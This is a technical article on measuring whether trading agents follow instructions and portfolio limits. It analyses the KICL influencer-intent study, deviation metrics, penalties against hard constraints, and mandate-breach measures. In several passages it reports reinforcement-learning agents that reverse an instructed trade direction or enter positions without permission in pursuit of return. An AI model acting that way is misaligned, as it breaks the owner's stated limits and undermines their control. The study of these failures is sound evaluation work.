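A starts with $100 and ends with $100 × 1.012 × 0.996 × 0.994 = $100.19. Its peak was $101.20 after day 1, so its maximum drawdown is 1.00%. B gains every day, so it has no drawdown, and it ends with $106.15. The reference policy would have lost 1.01%.

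On the three silent days, A holds nothing and B holds a position each day, so the unsupported entry rate is 0/3 for A and 3/3 for B. On the three signal days, A takes the same side as the reference, while B takes the opposite side on days 2 and 3, so the reversal rate is 0/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The daily gaps between A and the reference are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.08. For B they are 0, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.58.

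In another case, every position stays the same but the asset's return has the opposite sign on days 2 to 6.

| | A | B | A, flipped | B, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | 0.19% | 6.15% | 2.21% | −3.95% |
| Maximum drawdown | 1.00% | 0% | 0% | 4.91% |
| Daily Sharpe ratio | 0.05 | 2.24 | 0.76 | −0.72 |
| Daily tracking error | 0.35% | 1.03% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| Unsupported entry rate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
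| Direction reversal rate | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Baseline deviation | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

With the original prices, B beats A on return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown, even though B departed from its instructions on five of the six days. Six days are far too few to estimate a Sharpe ratio, but a longer run of profitable violations would produce the same ranking. Profitable violations can improve all three measures at once, so adding risk measures to the return may not reveal them, and may even make the agent that broke its instructions look safer.

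When the prices are flipped, B scores badly on the same three measures, even though its actions have not changed. The three deviation measures have the same values in both markets because their formulas don't use prices.

Tracking error is higher for B than for A both times, so here it would have shown the owner that something was wrong, but not what. On day 2, B's short position of 0.5 put its return 1 percentage point away from the reference's. A long position of 1.5, on the correct side, would have produced a gap of the same size.

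### When holding counts as entering

Liu and colleagues define the unsupported entry rate inconsistently. The verbal definition is how often the agent opens a position without a signal. Their summary of the measures defines it as the fraction of entries that lack a signal, which has a different denominator. The formula counts every step without a signal on which the agent has a position, regardless of what it held the day before.

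This formula conflicts with the paper's own rule for permitted actions. On a silent step, that rule requires an agent with no position to stay out of the market, but lets an agent with a position keep it or close it. Since an action is the position held, keeping a position is a nonzero action, which the formula counts as unsupported on a silent step.

A third agent, C, holds 0.5 on all six days. It enters on a signal, never takes the opposite side, and keeps its position after the signals stop, all of which the rule allows. Its unsupported entry rate is 3/3, the same as B's.

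The fix is to count a silent step only if the agent had no position on the previous step or has switched sides since. C's rate then falls to 0, while B's stays at 1 because B switches sides on each of days 4, 5 and 6. Under the "fraction of entries" wording, B would score 0.6, because three of its five entries (counting each switch of sides as one entry) come on silent days. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact formula.

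Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero for their agent, which the paper allows to be read in two ways. If they applied the formula as printed, the agent held no position above the threshold on any silent step, so it never used its permission to hold. If their software also checked the previous position, zero means only that the agent opened no new positions.

Both versions allow an agent to enlarge a position while there are no signals. The rule restricts only direction, so an agent whose position is 1% of the account when the signals stop can raise it to 50% and still comply. An owner who objects to this needs a separate limit on position increases.

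### Thresholds and inaction

B's unsupported entry rate of 1 assumes a small action threshold, τ₂. If τ₂ were 0.5, B's positions would not exceed it and the rate would drop to 0. A generous threshold is especially risky with many assets, because it applies to each one separately. With τ₂ at 1%, an agent could invest 90% of the account without any signal, by holding 0.9% in each of 100 stocks, and its rate would still be 0.

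A τ₂ below τ₁ causes the opposite error. Suppose the reference holds 0.0004, just under the entry threshold of 0.0005, and τ₂ is 0.0001. The step counts as silent, so an agent that copies the reference exactly is counted as making an unsupported entry. Setting τ₂ at least as high as τ₁ prevents this.

European regulators had similar trouble with thresholds when they looked for *closet index funds*, which claim to be actively managed but stay close to their benchmark. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, described its search in *Supervisory work on potential closet index tracking*. International Adviser reported that 15% of funds were potential closet indexers with cut-offs of 60% for active share and 4% for tracking error, but only about 7% were with cut-offs of 50% and 3%. Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF (2017), noted that ESMA had pointed out the limits of a mainly quantitative analysis.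 It then examined how managers ran their funds and what they had told investors. According to Mondaq, that left one possible case among the funds based in Luxembourg. A high deviation score for a trading agent is likewise best treated as a reason to read the log.

All three measures are also lenient towards an agent that ignores its signals. If the reference signal is buy and the agent holds nothing, the product aₜbₜ is zero, so the step does not count as a reversal. It doesn't count as an unsupported entry either, because there was a signal. The rule for permitted actions requires a position on the signal's side, so an agent that never trades breaks the rule at every signal but scores zero on both rates. Reporting the share of signal steps on which the agent held no position fixes this.

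### Averages over silent days

The idle agent's baseline deviation is above zero but can be tiny. If 96.29% of steps are silent and the reference policy holds an average of 10% of the account on the rest, the idle agent's deviation is 0.0371 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0037.

Silent days dilute serious violations in the same way. Suppose that after the first six days, A and B both stay in cash for 54 more days, all silent. B's baseline deviation drops from 0.58 to 0.058 and its unsupported entry rate from 1 to 0.05, although its behavior in the first six days is unchanged. Its direction reversal rate stays at 0.67 because the denominator includes only signal days.

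The dilution can rank agents in the wrong order. If the proportion of silent steps is the same, an agent that takes the exact opposite of every 10% position and stays out otherwise deviates by 0.20 on 3.71% of steps, so its baseline deviation is 0.0074. A second agent that copies every signal but keeps 1% of the account in the asset during silent steps scores 0.0096, which is worse than the score of the agent that reversed every signal.

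Calculating baseline deviation separately for signal steps and silent steps removes the problem. The first agent then has a deviation of 0.20 on signal steps and 0 on silent ones, and the second has 0 and 0.01. The report should also give the number of signal steps, because a reversal rate based on four signals can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

The size of a deviation should also be compared with the size of the positions. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, the reference held 6.15% of the account in Tesla and their agent held 2.81%. The gap is only 0.033 of the account, but the agent held less than half of what the reference did. Dividing the deviation by the average size of the reference's positions shows how large such a gap is in relative terms.

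### Small deviations that accumulate

Small differences in action can also lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this outside finance, with policies trained on an imperfect reward and held close to a trusted base policy. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy because its reward included the cost of insulin. Its individual doses looked similar, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for almost any penalty on differences in action, there is no general guarantee of how well the policy will do on the true goal.

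One recommended way to measure departure from a reference policy is to compare how often the trained policy and the reference policy reach each situation. In a diabetes simulation, penalizing differences in the situations reached raised the true reward about a third above the reference policy's, while penalizing differences in action left it about the same.

The same thing happens in trading if an evaluator compares orders instead of positions. Suppose a reference policy buys 1% of the account in shares on odd days and sells it on even days, while an agent makes the same purchases but never sells. Their orders differ by 1% of the account every second day, an average of 0.5% a day. After 60 days, ignoring price changes, the agent holds 30% of the account in shares and the reference holds none. The average gap between their positions over that period is 15% of the account, thirty times the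 average gap between their orders.

The measures of Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because the actions they compare are positions, but they cover only the holdings. Two accounts with similar positions may have different drawdowns or amounts of cash left, so an evaluator should compare those as well.

### Perfect copies and poor references

An agent that copies the reference exactly scores zero on all three measures. Liu and colleagues included a rule-based policy that does this. An owner gains nothing by paying for a learned agent that does the same, because the owner can already run the reference itself.

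In the fund industry, this is the main complaint about closet indexers. Cremers and Petajisto found that the non-index funds with the lowest active share trailed their benchmarks by 1.42% to 1.83% a year after expenses. Danieli and colleagues also associate potential closet indexing in Europe with lower performance.

Distance from a reference policy is poor evidence of skill. Cremers and Petajisto also reported that the funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks, but Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski (2016) re-examined the same sample in *Deactivating Active Share* and found that, among funds with the same benchmark, active share was as likely to go with worse performance as with better. The value of a deviation therefore has to be judged by comparing the agent's results directly with the reference's.

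The reference may also misrepresent the intent. About 47% of the YouTube commentary in Liu and colleagues' data is conditional, such as advice to wait until Tesla's price breaks out of its range. A score built from sentiment and confidence cannot represent such conditions. In their Tesla case, which they label neutral or wait-oriented, the reference still held up to 18% of the account in Tesla shares. An agent that stayed out until the breakout might have followed the influencer more closely than the reference did, but it would have scored worse on these measures.

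Even an accurate reference can be a bad strategy. In the six-day example with the original prices, a perfect copy would have lost 1.01%, and A did better only because it cut its position faster than the reference. Safder and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated bubble, where they knew the asset's true value. They gave some agents their instructions once and repeated them to others at every step. The agents with repeated instructions made decisions that fitted the true value 78.4% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the rest. Safder and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents following cautious instructions that kept them from buying when the asset was cheap.

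A deviation score does not measure how well the reference policy itself performs, because it is calculated relative to that policy. The evaluator should run the reference alone over the same dates and report its return and drawdown next to the agent's. If the reference loses money, a deviation score near zero means that the agent closely followed a losing policy.

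## An experiment on agents that must keep to a stated direction

The influencer-based reference policy comes from an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026. Their agent receives investment advice that names an asset and a direction but little else. It decides the rest, such as how much to buy, but must never turn a buy into a sell. They call the method KOL-Intent-Constrained Learning (KICL), where KOL stands for "key opinion leader", their term for an influencer. They score every agent on return, drawdown and deviation together, so the results show whether an agent that follows its instructions also trades safely.

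### What influencers leave out

Liu and colleagues collected video transcripts from 18 influencers on YouTube and posts from 14 on X, dating from January 2022 to March 2025. For each company mentioned, they checked which parts of a trading instruction the influencer had given.

| Part of the instruction | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| When to enter | 33.1% | 5.5% |
| How much to hold | 12.5% | 0.6% |
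| How long to hold | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| When to exit | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Complete instruction | 1.86% | 0% |

Influencers posted no follow-up within 90 days in 83% of cases on YouTube and 66% on X, so anyone who bought on their advice usually had to decide alone when to sell.

An agent that works for a client could ask for the missing details, but one that follows a public video has nobody to ask. *Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (2024) tested whether language models ask for missing details and found that they often asked for things they did not need, including details the user had already given.

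KICL therefore treats the direction as the intent and leaves everything else to the agent. The reference policy uses only the date, asset, sentiment and confidence, so any position size or exit that an influencer names has no effect on the deviation measures.

### From advice to a position

KICL turns advice into a position in three steps.

1. A language model's reading of the influencer's sentiment and confidence becomes the reference action bₜ, after adjustments for total exposure, a cap on each asset and the previous portfolio.
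2. A neural network adds a learned correction δₜ, which gives the proposed position aₜ = bₜ + δₜ. On a silent step bₜ is zero, so the correction is the whole position.
3. A hard constraint removes any direction that the rules do not permit. On a signal step the agent must take the signal's side, and on a silent step it may only keep or close a position it already has.

The network has separate branches for signal steps and silent steps. Its inputs include the text, the asset, the last position and the number of days since the last signal. It also receives six market figures: returns over one and five days, volatility over five and 20 days, unusual trading volume, and the distance of the price from its 20-day average. Liu and colleagues kept the market data basic so that any gain would not come mostly from better market information.

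In one case, an influencer on X wrote that FXI, a fund of large Chinese companies, might be among the best performers. On 2 December 2024, the reference held 5.54% of the account in the fund and KICL held 9.38%, a correction of +3.84 percentage points. In the Tesla case, the reference held 18.17% on 6 January 2025 and KICL held 12.15%, a correction of −6.02 points. KICL increased one position and reduced the other, but kept both in the direction the influencer had stated.

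These cases give less evidence that KICL can decide how long to hold. On all four listed dates when the reference held nothing, KICL held nothing either. The rules allowed it to keep a position after the signal ended, but in these two cases it seems to have adjusted the size and followed the reference's exit timing.

### Why a return-maximiser departs from its instructions

Liu and colleagues argue that training for return alone cannot be relied on to preserve the intent. The argument uses the *action value* Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s. A return-maximiser picks the action with the highest estimate. It therefore departs from the reference action b whenever some other action satisfies

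Q(s, a) > Q(s, b)

Suppose the reference puts 6% of the account into a share. This position has an estimated value of 0.020, while a 4% short position has an estimated value of 0.021. The agent sells short, against the influencer's direction, for an expected gain of 0.001. It would do so however small the gain or unreliable the estimate. More accurate estimates would not solve the problem, because an influencer's advice is rarely the most profitable action available.

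The second part of the argument concerns the training data. Of 1,229,021 recorded steps, 45,626 carry a signal and 1,183,395 do not, a ratio of 25.9 silent steps to each signal step. If every step counts equally, the training loss (the error that training reduces) is

L = 0.037 × L_signal + 0.963 × L_silent

where the two terms on the right are the average losses on the two kinds of step. Unless the signal steps produce much larger adjustments, most of the training goes into steps on which only market data provide new information.

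This second part is weaker. A network that receives the signal as an input can learn to behave differently when a signal arrives, even if signals are rare. Many steps without a signal could also teach an agent to stay out of the market, which is what the rules require when it has no position. The imbalance is a good reason to separate the two cases, as KICL does, but it does not by itself make an agent break the rules.

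### Penalties and their price

During training, KICL subtracts three penalties from an action's estimated value: one for distance from the reference (default weight 0.03), one for reversing its direction (0.05) and one for entering without a signal (0.02). A departure from the reference is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the estimated value by more than the sum of its penalties.

In the example above, suppose that distance is the plain difference between the two positions and a reversal counts as 1. The short position of 4% is 0.10 away from the reference, so the penalties add up to 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.053. An advantage of 0.001 is no longer enough to justify the reversal, but 0.06 would be.

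Larger weights would penalise disobedience more heavily but would usually reduce performance somewhat. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different penalties on a simulated vehicle that had to follow a path without leaving its lane. The path itself left the lane in places, so no agent could follow it perfectly and stay inside. Raising the penalty for leaving the lane from 1 to 1,000 increased the share of test runs that stayed inside it throughout from 1.8% to 100%, but also increased the typical sideways error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. KICL avoids the search for a suitable weight by adding the hard constraint, which blocks a forbidden direction whatever its estimated value.

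### The test and its results

For the main test, Liu and colleagues selected ten influencers on each platform. They split the data by date, using the first 60% for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 20% for testing. If the data were spread evenly over the 39 months, the test set would cover about eight months.

They compared KICL with eight other methods:

- RMB is the rule-based policy that copies the reference, and HAP is another hand-written rule.
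- BC, or behavioural cloning, imitates recorded actions without regard to reward. SUP-DELTA is another method from the imitation and supervised group.
- IQL, AWAC, CQL and TD3+BC are general-purpose methods for learning from a fixed record.

The results on X were as follows. UER is the unsupported entry rate, DRR the direction reversal rate and BD the baseline deviation.

| X | Return | Sharpe ratio | Drawdown | UER | DRR | BD |
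|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB (copy) | 2% | 0.30 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| HAP | 0% | −0.07 | 11% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| BC | 1% | −0.02 | 11% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| SUP-DELTA | 2% | 0.30 | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| IQL | 1% | −0.03 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| AWAC | 3% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| CQL | −1% | −0.09 | 9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| TD3+BC | −2% | −0.39 | 8% | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
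| KICL | 11% | 0.47 | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Every method had a higher return on YouTube.

| YouTube | Return | Sharpe ratio | Drawdown | UER | DRR | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB (copy) | 27% | 2.52 | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| HAP | 12% | 2.43 | 7% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| BC | 9% | 1.94 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| SUP-DELTA | 29% | 2.47 | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| IQL | 12% | 2.43 | 8% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
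| AWAC | 12% | 2.41 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| CQL | 1% | 0.51 | 5% | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| TD3+BC | −1% | 0.03 | 6% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| KICL | 29% | 2.56 | 16% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

KICL's clearest success was on X, where it returned nine percentage points more than the copy. On YouTube it returned 29%, only about two points more than the copy's 27%, tied with SUP-DELTA on return, and had a Sharpe ratio barely above the copy's. An owner there would have got most of the benefit from the copy, without any learning. Neither comparison includes an index fund held over the same dates, so the 29% may partly reflect a rising market.

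Liu and colleagues calculated these figures at decision events and plotted the daily value curves separately, so the daily drawdowns may be deeper than those reported. The Sharpe ratios are also hard to compare with those from other studies because the published formula assumes daily returns.

They also report a win rate against the reference, but it is hard to interpret. The copy should tie with the reference every time, yet its win rate is 70% on X and 50% on YouTube.

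### Does the pursuit of return explain the deviations?

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is the most informative comparison because KICL's training builds on it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced the method as a way to avoid estimating the value of any action missing from the record. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts: learning how good each situation is, then how good each recorded action is, and finally imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.

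The first part uses an average that gives more weight to better outcomes. In KICL, an error has a weight of 0.7 when a recorded action is better than the current estimate and 0.3 when it is worse. If two recorded actions in the same situation are worth 0 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the IQL estimate is 0.7. The policy therefore favors recorded actions that are better than average, rather than searching all possible actions for the best one.

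So the argument about return-maximisers does not describe IQL exactly, and the pursuit of return probably explains few of its deviations. BC, which ignores reward and so cannot have deviated in pursuit of return, had an unsupported entry rate of 0.22 on X and 0.27 on YouTube, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 for IQL. Their reversal rates were also close.

The recorded actions are a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues generated them by smoothing a path around the reference signal, not by recording real traders, so they lag behind the signal. When the reference drops from 10% to zero, the smoothed position may still be 5% the next day, which the published formula counts as an unsupported entry. When the reference switches from buying to selling short, the smoothed position may stay long for a while and count as a reversal. An agent that imitated these actions well would repeat both faults.

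The average also combines accounts with very different rates. IQL's unsupported entry rate was 0.86 for one X account, intocryptoverse, and averaged 0.12 for the other nine.

CQL and TD3+BC fit the argument better. Both estimate values for actions outside the record during training, and both departed from the reference far more often, with unsupported entry rates from 0.79 to 0.94. But they also had the lowest returns on both platforms, so if they departed because other actions had higher estimated values, those estimates were poor. Disobedience generally didn't increase returns in this experiment, which is consistent with the argument because it predicts disobedience either way.

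Liu and colleagues measured how often each method's agent broke the direction rules on the events where it beat the reference. The rate was above zero for BC, IQL, AWAC and HAP, and particularly high for CQL and TD3+BC on YouTube. An evaluator who rewarded every gain over the reference would also have rewarded those breaches.

### Zero violations by design

KICL's two zeros follow from the hard constraint. The software checks the direction last, after the network has proposed a position, so even an untrained network with random corrections would score zero on both rates. The zeros confirm that the constraint worked, but they don't show what the network had learned.

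Like KICL, the copy and SUP-DELTA scored zero on both rates on both platforms, so the claim that KICL is better than these simpler methods depends on its returns.

The published comparison omits two results that would show how much of the compliance came from the agent. The first is the share of steps on which the constraint changed the network's proposal. The second is a test of ordinary IQL with the same constraint. IQL would then also have zero violations, and any remaining difference from KICL would come from KICL's other parts.

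The zeros also depend on how well the language model understood the influencer. In *VideoConviction*, Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues (2025) had experts label 687 stock recommendations in 288 YouTube videos and then gave the same material to language models. The models often mistook general commentary for a firm recommendation and had trouble judging how strongly the speaker believed it. In KICL, mistaking commentary for a recommendation can create a signal where the influencer gave none, and an agent that trades on it counts as perfectly faithful. Misjudging the influencer's confidence changes the size of the reference position. With fully positive sentiment, raising the confidence from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.66 to 0.92.

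### Removing parts of the method

Liu and colleagues tested KICL with some parts missing to find out which ones mattered. The changes below are relative to the reference policy's results.

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Baseline deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned correction, no reinforcement learning | −12.2% | −6.1% | +0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning, no separate branches | +6.9% | −4.2% | +0.0083 |
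| Full KICL | +18.9% | +1.1% | +0.0077 |
| KICL without the hard constraint | −65.8% | −29.8% | +0.0306 |

The last row means that the account's return was 65.8% lower than the reference's, not that the account lost 65.8% of its money. For example, a reference return of 20% would have become about 7%.

Full KICL raised the return by 18.9% but the Sharpe ratio by only 1.1%, which means most of the extra return came with extra volatility. The ablation doesn't match the main results, where KICL's return averaged 20% over the two platforms and the copy's averaged 14.5%, a relative gain of about 38%. The ablation probably used different runs or a different way of averaging, so its percentages are better read as a ranking of the versions than as precise effects.

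An agent that knew the true value of every action could never gain from a constraint, because a constraint only removes options. The fall in return when the constraint was removed therefore suggests that the agent was choosing actions it had overvalued. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect outside finance. Learners trained on small datasets did much better when a shield limited them to safe actions, because they had too little information to estimate the values accurately. With larger datasets, the unshielded learners caught up.

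If the same explanation holds for KICL, the gain from the constraint depends on how badly the agent estimates values. An agent that estimates them more accurately might earn more without the constraint, in which case obeying it would lower the owner's return. The 65.8% figure is a good reason to keep the constraint in KICL, but it does not show that obedience is profitable in general.

### Enforcement at the moment of decision

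A further test applied the hard constraint only during training, only at the moment of decision, at both times or at neither. The version constrained only at the moment of decision had nearly the same return and deviation as the version constrained at both times. The version constrained only during training behaved much more like the one without the hard constraint.

The network evidently had not learned to follow the rule without the constraint. In this experiment, an owner who removed the constraint after training would have lost most of its protection, even though the agent had never been allowed to break the rule while learning.

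Training under a constraint may still be useful. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* compared several methods on a simulated drone that had to fly a loop below a ceiling. One method trained its main policy with no knowledge of the ceiling and added a shield afterwards. Another kept its safety layer in place throughout training. The drone never hit the ceiling under either method, but its typical position error was 1.99 metres with the first and 0.59 metres with the second. The methods differed in other ways too, so training is only a possible reason for the gap. An agent that trains with its limits in place may learn to make better use of the actions they allow, which would improve its performance without changing its violation count.

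### Ten accounts on X

KICL's 11% return on X is an average over ten influencers, and the individual results vary widely.

| Influencer on X | KICL return | IQL return | KICL drawdown | IQL drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goldseek | 62.5% | −5.3% | 27.6% | 8.3% |
| Jake_Wujastyk | 46.2% | 19.4% | 37.2% | 10.4% |
| EliteOptions2 | 25.6% | 10.7% | 18.4% | 10.8% |
| Stocktwits | 25.5% | 6.7% | 29.4% | 10.1% |
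| GoldTelegraph | 5.0% | −3.3% | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| traderstewie | −8.3% | −0.6% | 37.6% | 6.0% |
| bespokeinvest | −11.1% | −5.1% | 29.1% | 6.4% |
| Mr_Derivatives | −11.1% | 6.5% | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Stephanie_Link | −11.3% | −10.8% | 28.9% | 7.2% |
| intocryptoverse | −14.4% | −4.9% | 39.9% | 13.1% |

KICL lost money on five of the ten accounts, and its median return was −1.7%. Its average return came almost entirely from its two best accounts, because the other eight returns add up to almost zero. IQL lost money on six accounts, but wherever KICL lost money, it lost more than IQL did, and KICL's drawdown was deeper on all ten.

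When an influencer is wrong, an agent that must follow the influencer's direction can hold a smaller position or exit early, but it may not take the opposite side. Influencers are often wrong. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* summarises research in which most financial influencers gave advice that would have trailed the market by an average of 2.3% a month. Galarnyk and colleagues found that even the recommendations made with the most conviction did worse than an S&P 500 fund.

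The way Liu and colleagues chose their influencers does not prevent this. Their ranking score is 60% audience engagement and 40% the posts' relevance to finance, and it ignores past accuracy. That is reasonable for a study of influential advice, but less so for an owner who hopes to profit from it. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) likewise warns that keeping to trading rules does not guarantee a profit.

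### Faithful agents with deep drawdowns

In the main results, the three methods with no direction violations had larger drawdowns than the six others. On X, their drawdowns were 32% or 33%, compared with 8% to 11% for the others. On YouTube, they were 16%, compared with 5% to 8%.

KICL's deep drawdown therefore seems to come mainly from the reference, because a plain copy of the reference had almost the same drawdown. The other methods may have fallen less only because they held smaller positions. The average share of each account held in cash would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues do not report it alongside the drawdowns.

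The rule on direction leaves the agent free to choose the size of its positions, so it could follow the rule and still limit its risk. If KICL had taken positions a third as large on X and kept the rest in cash, every trade would still have been on the permitted side. The average drawdown would have been roughly 12% and the return perhaps 4%, compared with 10% and 1% for IQL. On YouTube, the same change would have brought no clear advantage over IQL, because the two Sharpe ratios were already close. Training gave KICL little incentive to reduce its positions, since its reward reflected the portfolio's return and the training penalties concerned only the reference.

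The agent with the higher return on an account can also do worse on both risk measures. For Sven Carlin's YouTube channel, KICL returned 15.2% and IQL 5.2%, but KICL's drawdown was 13.0% compared with IQL's 2.9%, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.46 compared with 2.20. An owner who asked only that the agent keep to the influencer's direction would choose KICL, while one who cared more about losses than about following the influencer would choose IQL.

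An owner may well want an agent to follow a stated direction and also limit its drawdown. If the instruction had been to follow each X account's direction and never fall more than 20% from the peak, KICL would have followed the direction on all ten accounts but exceeded the drawdown limit on nine. IQL would have stayed within the limit on all ten, but it took positions without a signal on every one. Only KICL on EliteOptions2, with a drawdown of 18.4%, would have met both conditions.

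## Measuring breaches of written portfolio limits

The influencer experiment fixed the direction of each trade and left the position size to the agent. A mandate instead limits position sizes and lets the agent choose its trades, so an evaluator can check whether the agent complied without needing a reference policy.

### From a written mandate to yes-or-no tests

To test a written limit, an evaluator must specify a quantity to compute from the portfolio weights, a threshold, and whether the threshold is a maximum or a minimum. For the limit "Equities may make up at most 80% of the portfolio", the evaluator adds up the weights of the equity funds and checks that the sum is no higher than 0.80. The portfolio complies only if it passes the test for every limit.

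Most limits are sums of this kind, but some are more complicated. ESMA's *Article 52* gives the diversification rules for UCITS, a common type of European investment fund. Countries may let a fund hold up to 10% of its assets in the securities of one issuer, but the holdings that are each above 5% must then total no more than 40%. In an example from Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF (2024), a fund has holdings of 9%, 8%, 8%, 9% and 9%. Each is below 10%, but they total 43%, so the fund breaches the 40% limit.

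Under this rule, a tiny trade can cause a sizeable breach. If a fund has four holdings of 9% and a fifth of exactly 5%, only the first four count, and they total 36%. Raising the fifth to 5.1% brings the whole holding into the count, and the total rises to 41.1%.

A yes-or-no test suits only limits that the owner regards as absolute. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that manages an institution's investments under a policy statement. The list of 18 permitted asset classes and a 6% cap on forecast tracking error are hard limits. The agents may exceed other bounds if they explain why, and a human can then approve or reject the deviation. Counting approved deviations as breaches would understate how well such a system follows its policy.

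Luxembourg's rules also separate breaches by cause. According to CMS's *Reform of Circular 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches*, a breach is *active* if it results from the fund's own decisions, or from its failure to act when the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. A breach is *passive* if it results from events beyond the fund's control, such as price movements. Qwen3-Max's breach would probably be passive, because a price rise took its ether holding above 15%. If a maturing bond pushes a fund's bank deposits over their 20% limit, the CSSF considers the breach active because the fund knew the maturity date. An evaluator of a trading agent can likewise report the rates of active and passive breaches separately.

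Elvinger Hoss' *Key takeaways from CSSF Circular 24/856 on the protection of investors* notes that the regulator accepts no tolerance threshold for breaches of investment rules, however small, although it does accept one for errors in calculating a fund's value.

### One portfolio under three sets of limits

The mandate of Yıldız and colleagues has six rules, whose thresholds change with the market regime. Five limit the shares of equities, bonds and commodities. The sixth limits concentration, the sum of the squared portfolio weights, which is 0.10 for ten equal holdings and 1 for a single holding.

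Suppose a portfolio has 25% and 20% in two equity funds, 20% and 13% in two bond funds, and 22% in gold. Its concentration is 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.13² + 0.22² ≈ 0.208. The table gives each threshold, with the *slack* in brackets. Slack is the threshold minus the measured value for a ceiling, and the measured value minus the threshold for a floor, so it is negative when the portfolio breaks the rule.

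| Rule | Portfolio | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, at most | 0.208 | 0.35 (+0.142) | 0.28 (+0.072) | 0.40 (+0.192) |
| Equities, at least | 45% | 40% (+5) | 15% (+30) | 0% (+45) |
| Equities, at most | 45% | 80% (+35) | 50% (+5) | 30% (−15) |
| Bonds, at least | 33% | 10% (+23) | 25% (+8) | 30% (+3) |
| Bonds, at most | 33% | 40% (+7) | 60% (+27) | 100% (+67) |
| Commodities, at least | 22% | 0% (+22) | 5% (+17) | 15% (+7) |

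The portfolio complies in a bull market and in a bear market but breaks the equity cap in a crisis. Three measures describe this.

- The *violation rate* is the number of days with at least one broken limit, divided by all days. If the agent holds this portfolio for ten days, of which two are crisis days, the rate is 20%.
- The *depth of breach* is the size of the negative slack, here 15 percentage points. If the portfolio breaks several limits at once, the evaluator can report the largest.
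- The *distance to the nearest limit* is the smallest slack on a day without a breach. Here it is 5 points in both the bull and the bear market.

Concentration is measured in different units from the other five rules, so its slack belongs in a separate figure. A slack of 0.072 in concentration cannot be compared with a slack of 5 points in equities.

The violation rate counts a breach of 0.1 points the same as one of 40, and one broken rule the same as six. This suits an owner who regards any breach as a compliance event, but two agents with the same rate can pose very different risks. Measuring how far each breach goes past the limit helps distinguish them. On days without a breach, distance to the nearest limit is useful because an agent that stays 0.1 points below a cap is likely to cross it at the next price movement.

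Averaging over rules instead of days can hide how often an agent breaches its limits. An agent that breaks exactly one of seven rules every day satisfies 86% of its rules, but its violation rate, the share of days with any breach, is 100%. Li, Tam and Yeung report both measures in *Investor Preference-Aware Portfolio Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for portfolios of ten stocks under seven constraints. Their system combines a learned agent with a search program that makes the smallest change needed for the agent's portfolio to fit the rules. On S&P 500 stocks, it met an average of 6.11 constraints a day and had a violation rate of 29%. The commercial optimiser Xpress met almost as many on Dow Jones stocks, 6.07 a day, but its violation rate was 86%.

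### Why an agent can stay within budget and still break the rules

The standard way to add limits to reinforcement learning is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it with a cost Cₜ at each step, alongside the reward Rₜ, and a budget d. The agent has to

maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

while keeping the expected value of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … at or below d

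According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), limits on expected total cost are the most common kind in the field, and limits that must hold at every step are the strictest.

Suppose each day with a breach counts as 1 against a budget of 5 for a 100-day run, with no discounting. The agent may then break the mandate on any five days, including the worst five days of a crisis. Because the budget limits the expected total, the agent could also comply fully in 95 runs out of 100 and break the mandate every day in the other five. With discounting, late breaches use up less of the budget than early ones.

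A cost that can fall below its limit creates another gap. If the cost is the share of equities and the budget is an average of 30%, an agent that holds 20%, 20%, 20% and 50% on four days averages 27.5% and passes, although it was 20 points over on the last day. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, avoid this by adding up only the excesses:

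total violation = Σ max(0, cost − limit)

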